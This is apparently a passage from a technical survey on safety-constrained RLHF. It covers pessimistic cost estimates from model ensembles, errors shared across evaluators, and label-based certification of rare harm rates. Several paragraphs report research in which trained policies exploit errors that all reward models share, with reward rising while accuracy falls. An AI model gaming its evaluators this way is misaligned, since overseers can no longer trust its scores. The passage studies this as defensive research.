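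PD-DPO automatically meets the requirement that the model class contain C*, because it allows any bounded cost. In SACPO, large systematic errors on held-out judgements could show that the requirement fails, but a good fit can't confirm that it holds for responses unlike those in the sample. Coverage can be measured if the features are fixed and known. If a neural network learns its own features, U measures distance only in the directions the network has learned to represent.

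Both theorems also assume that some policy has an average true cost strictly below the limit. This is the easiest assumption to check, since a developer can ask annotators to label the responses of a policy that refuses everything doubtful. SACPO's bound also requires λ to be close to its optimal value, which is unknown. Du and colleagues compare a rival method that requires the truly best policy to be feasible under the learned cost model, an assumption they call hard to verify.

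Du and colleagues address poor coverage with a second version of PD-DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. It lowers the harm estimate for responses whose harm is uncertain, so that the policy tries them and annotators can judge them. The bound no longer depends on the original data's coverage, but it still grows with the number of possible responses.

### Constraining a pessimistic estimate

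For a policy that is about to answer users, the opposite treatment of uncertainty is safer. Suppose C̃ is an upper estimate of cost that is at least as high as C* on average over the policy's responses. Then

E[C*] ≤ E[C̃],

and keeping the average of C̃ within the limit does the same for the true cost. SACPO's C + α·U is an estimate of this kind, although α is too large for it to be practical.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more usable formula from a game against an adversary. Instead of one score, the model gives each response a probability distribution p over possible scores. The adversary may replace p with a worse distribution but pays a price for moving away from it, measured by KL divergence. Their formula is for rewards. With the sign reversed for cost, it becomes

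C̃ = η log E_p[e^(C/η)],

where η sets the price. A high price gives the ordinary average, and as the price approaches zero, C̃ approaches the highest score that p allows. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then C̃ = μ + σ²/(2η), which is the average plus a penalty for disagreement.

In practice, p often comes from an ensemble of separately trained cost models. For example, four of five models might score a response −3 while the fifth scores it 4.

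| Price η | Exact C̃ | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.0 | Unbounded |

When η is 1 or less, the one dissenting model is enough to make the response count as harmful. When η is 0.5, the normal approximation is already higher than any model's score, a problem Hahami and colleagues also point out. They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, although a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71 percent.

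Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is only as informative as the distribution behind it. A cost model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty. The usual training data also give a near-tie the same hard label as a near-unanimous judgement, which makes the model's confidence less reliable.

#### When every model makes the same mistake

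Now suppose that all five models score a harmful response −2 when its true cost is 6. The scores are identical, so C̃ is −2 at every value of η. Pessimism can even make such responses more common, because it penalizes harmful responses that only some models score as harmful, but not ones like this, which all five score as safe.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no one can detect an error of this kind from the scores alone. Their argument, applied to costs, is that adding any function h of the response to the true cost and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores, and the disagreement between them, unchanged. The same scores may therefore fit two versions of the true cost equally well, even if the ensemble is right under one and badly wrong under the other. Ruling out either version requires outside evidence about harm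 or an assumption about the errors.

Adding more models helps only with the errors they don't share. If each of J models has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then the variance of their average error is

σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

When the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging a hundred only as much as 1.98. Afrin and Shihab also bound the error in an average score when a search picks the best of many responses. Suppose the shared and separate parts of each model's error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the errors are not heavy-tailed, and the search picks from 1,000 responses. The bound on the expected error of the chosen response is then 5.3 points for one model, 4.1 for five and 3.7 for a hundred, which is about what the shared part would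 give alone.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models were much more robust than single models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on grade-school math against several evaluators became more accurate at first, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

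A stronger judge can expose some of the errors that a whole ensemble shares, but it makes errors too. If a developer treats a single judge as the truth, the judge's random noise looks the same as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors makes it possible to distinguish that noise from shared errors. Independence is most plausible when the judges work differently, which is harder to arrange for harm than for mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

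### Labeling the finished policy

If people label the finished policy's responses, the guarantee doesn't depend on the cost model being right. HC-RLHF's held-out test would work the same way with labels in place of scores. If a share p of the policy's responses would be labeled harmful, the chance that n random responses include none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if none of the n responses is labeled harmful, p is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The table gives the rounded number of labels needed for different limits on p.

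| Limit on the harmful share | No harmful labels | One harmful label | Five harmful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |

The developer must fix the number of labels in advance and would be wise to collect more than the minimum. A policy with a harmful share of 0.5 percent meets a limit of 1 percent, but there is only a 22 percent chance that 300 labels would include no harmful ones.

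The choice of bound matters a lot for rare harms. With 4,000 labels and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is again 1.7 percentage points, whatever the observed share. If none of the 4,000 responses is harmful, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.06 percent, about thirty times lower. Certifying a rate of at most 0.01 percent at 95 percent confidence, still with no harmful responses observed, would take about 150 million labels with Hoeffding's inequality and 30,000 with the exact calculation.

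Like HC-RLHF's test, these certificates hold however the developer trained the policy. But the labeled responses must be a random sample from the policy as users will encounter it, with the same prompts and sampling settings. An inaccurate cost model would make good candidates harder to find, but it wouldn't make a bad one more likely to pass. Testing many candidates does raise the chance that at least one bad policy passes. If ten bad policies each have a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one passes up to 40 percent of the time. Dividing the 5 percent among the ten tests fixes this, but it raises the number of labels needed to certify 1 percent from 300 per policy to 530.

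#### Setting a cutoff with conformal risk control

Labels can also be used to set the cutoff for a filter that replaces high-scoring responses with a refusal. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) chooses the cutoff so that the expected loss stays below a limit. Here the loss is 1 if a user sees a response that annotators would label harmful, and 0 otherwise. Raising the cutoff lets more responses through, so it never reduces this loss.

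The developer collects n labeled responses and finds the highest cutoff at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit,

where k is the number of harmful responses that would pass. With 999 labels and a limit of 1 percent, k can be at most 9. The proof treats the next response as one more draw from the same distribution as the labeled ones. It makes no assumption about the accuracy of the scores, so a poor cost model leads to a strict filter that blocks many harmless answers, but the limit still holds.

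The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over responses. In the example with 999 labels, the chosen cutoff could let through more than 1 percent in about 46 percent of samples, offset by samples in which it lets through less. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the method can target 0.01 percent with 9,999 labels, while a certificate with 95 percent confidence needs 30,000. The calibration is no longer valid if the developer retrains the policy, because the new responses come from a different distribution.

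Most of the work that applies these methods to language models concerns false statements. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes methods that split an answer into claims and remove those with doubtful scores, which often leaves the answer incomplete or unhelpful. It proposes shifting the model toward reliable and useful responses instead of editing them afterward. Several papers address problems closer to Safe RLHF's. *MultiRisk* (2025) uses score thresholds to address several risks at once, *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) balances competing objectives, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses tail risk.

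#### Combining a few labels with many scores

Scores are cheap, so a developer might want to use them to stretch a small set of labels. Prediction-powered inference does this, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, by combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. For the harmful share, the basic estimate is

(average prediction on many responses) + (average of label − prediction on the labeled responses).

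The second part estimates the cost model's average error on the policy's own responses, which is the term missing from the guarantees about scores. An inaccurate cost model therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A later version, PPI++, tunes the weight on the predictions so that a weak predictor adds little noise.

The table shows how much this would help for a policy with a harmful share of 2.45 percent, given 1,000 human labels and unlimited scores. Both cost models are invented.

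| Estimate | Standard error, percentage points | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.49 | 1,000 |
| Flags 86% of harmful and 14% of harmless responses, full weight | 1.11 | 200 |
| Same cost model, tuned weight | 0.47 | 1,100 |
| Flags 95% of harmful and 1% of harmless responses, tuned weight | 0.28 | 2,950 |

A cost model with 86 percent accuracy, about that of the later Beaver cost models, is almost no help here because its false alarms far outnumber the harmful responses. A very accurate cost model would roughly triple the value of the labels.

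Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same ingredients for a pass-or-fail test, and Safe RLHF's data is among the datasets they tried. They use the human labels to estimate how often a judge flags harmful responses (its true positive rate, or TPR) and harmless ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). At the limit α, the judge should flag a share

FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

of all responses. The policy passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that, with a margin that allows for errors in both estimated rates.

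In an example with a limit of 5 percent, 1,000 human labels of which 50 are harmful, and 10,000 responses scored by the weaker cost model in the table, a policy at the limit would be expected to have 17.6 percent of its responses flagged. A policy passes if fewer than 15.7 percent are flagged, which corresponds to a true harmful share of about 2.3 percent. A test using only the 1,000 human labels would pass a policy with an observed harmful share of up to 3.9 percent, so adding this cost model makes the test stricter than it needs to be. With the more accurate cost model, the 2.3 percent figure improves to 4.3 percent. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which the judge helps. They also find that every practical method falls well short of a test given the judge's exact error rates, and that prediction-powered methods have more statistical power than their own test. They argue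 for their test because it shows developers how the judge errs.

Human checks on automated judges are often small. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one annotator labeled 185 responses, chosen to include extra unsafe ones. The annotator and the judge agreed closely on unsafe compliance (Cohen's κ of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even perfect agreement on 185 random responses would leave room for a disagreement rate of 1.6 percent. That rate may be acceptable when comparing models, but it is far too high to certify that harm is rarer than one response in a thousand.

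Developers also tend to choose what to label next by looking for failures. Most prediction-powered methods assume that the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier labels, though newer versions allow some adaptive choices. Searching for difficult prompts is useful for training, but the developer needs a separate random sample for the certificate.

### The cost of certifying rare harms

Scores can't do much to reduce the number of labels needed for very rare harms, because the dangerous cases are the ones the cost model misses. Only labels on low-scoring responses can show how common these misses are, and certifying a limit of 0.01 percent on them still takes about 30,000 labels.

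A developer can label one sample of responses for all 14 of Safe RLHF's harm categories and use it to set an upper limit on the rate of each. The developer would need about 56,000 labeled responses, none harmful, to have 95 percent confidence that all 14 rates are below 0.01 percent. At one minute per response, that is over 900 hours of annotation for every new policy. If a harm is so severe that one case in ten million responses is too many, the developer would need 30 million labeled responses.

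Concentrating on risky prompts reduces the number of labels needed only if the developer already has reason to believe the policy is safe on the rest. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks about poisons, and the policy gives poison instructions only in reply to those prompts. An overall limit of 0.01 percent then allows it to do so for a tenth of them, and 30 clean labels on such prompts would be enough to show that it meets the limit. Showing that the other 999 prompts in a thousand are equally safe would again take about 30,000 labels.

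### From labels to actual harm

A certificate based on human labels limits the share of responses that annotators would call harmful. If annotators recognized 80 percent of truly harmful responses and raised no false alarms, a certified share of 0.01 percent would mean a true share of at most 0.0125 percent. This correction requires the annotators' actual recognition rate, which is unknown. Collecting more labels under the same guidelines can't reveal it, because Afrin and Shihab's argument also applies to errors that all annotators share.

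Estimating the shared error takes a different kind of evidence. A pharmacist could check the doses in a random sample of medical answers that annotators had passed. The same correction as in prediction-powered inference would then apply, with the pharmacist's verdict in place of the label. If the pharmacist found no dangerous dose in 300 such answers, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the passed medical answers contain one. Estimating how many readers would act on a wrong dose would require following up with users.
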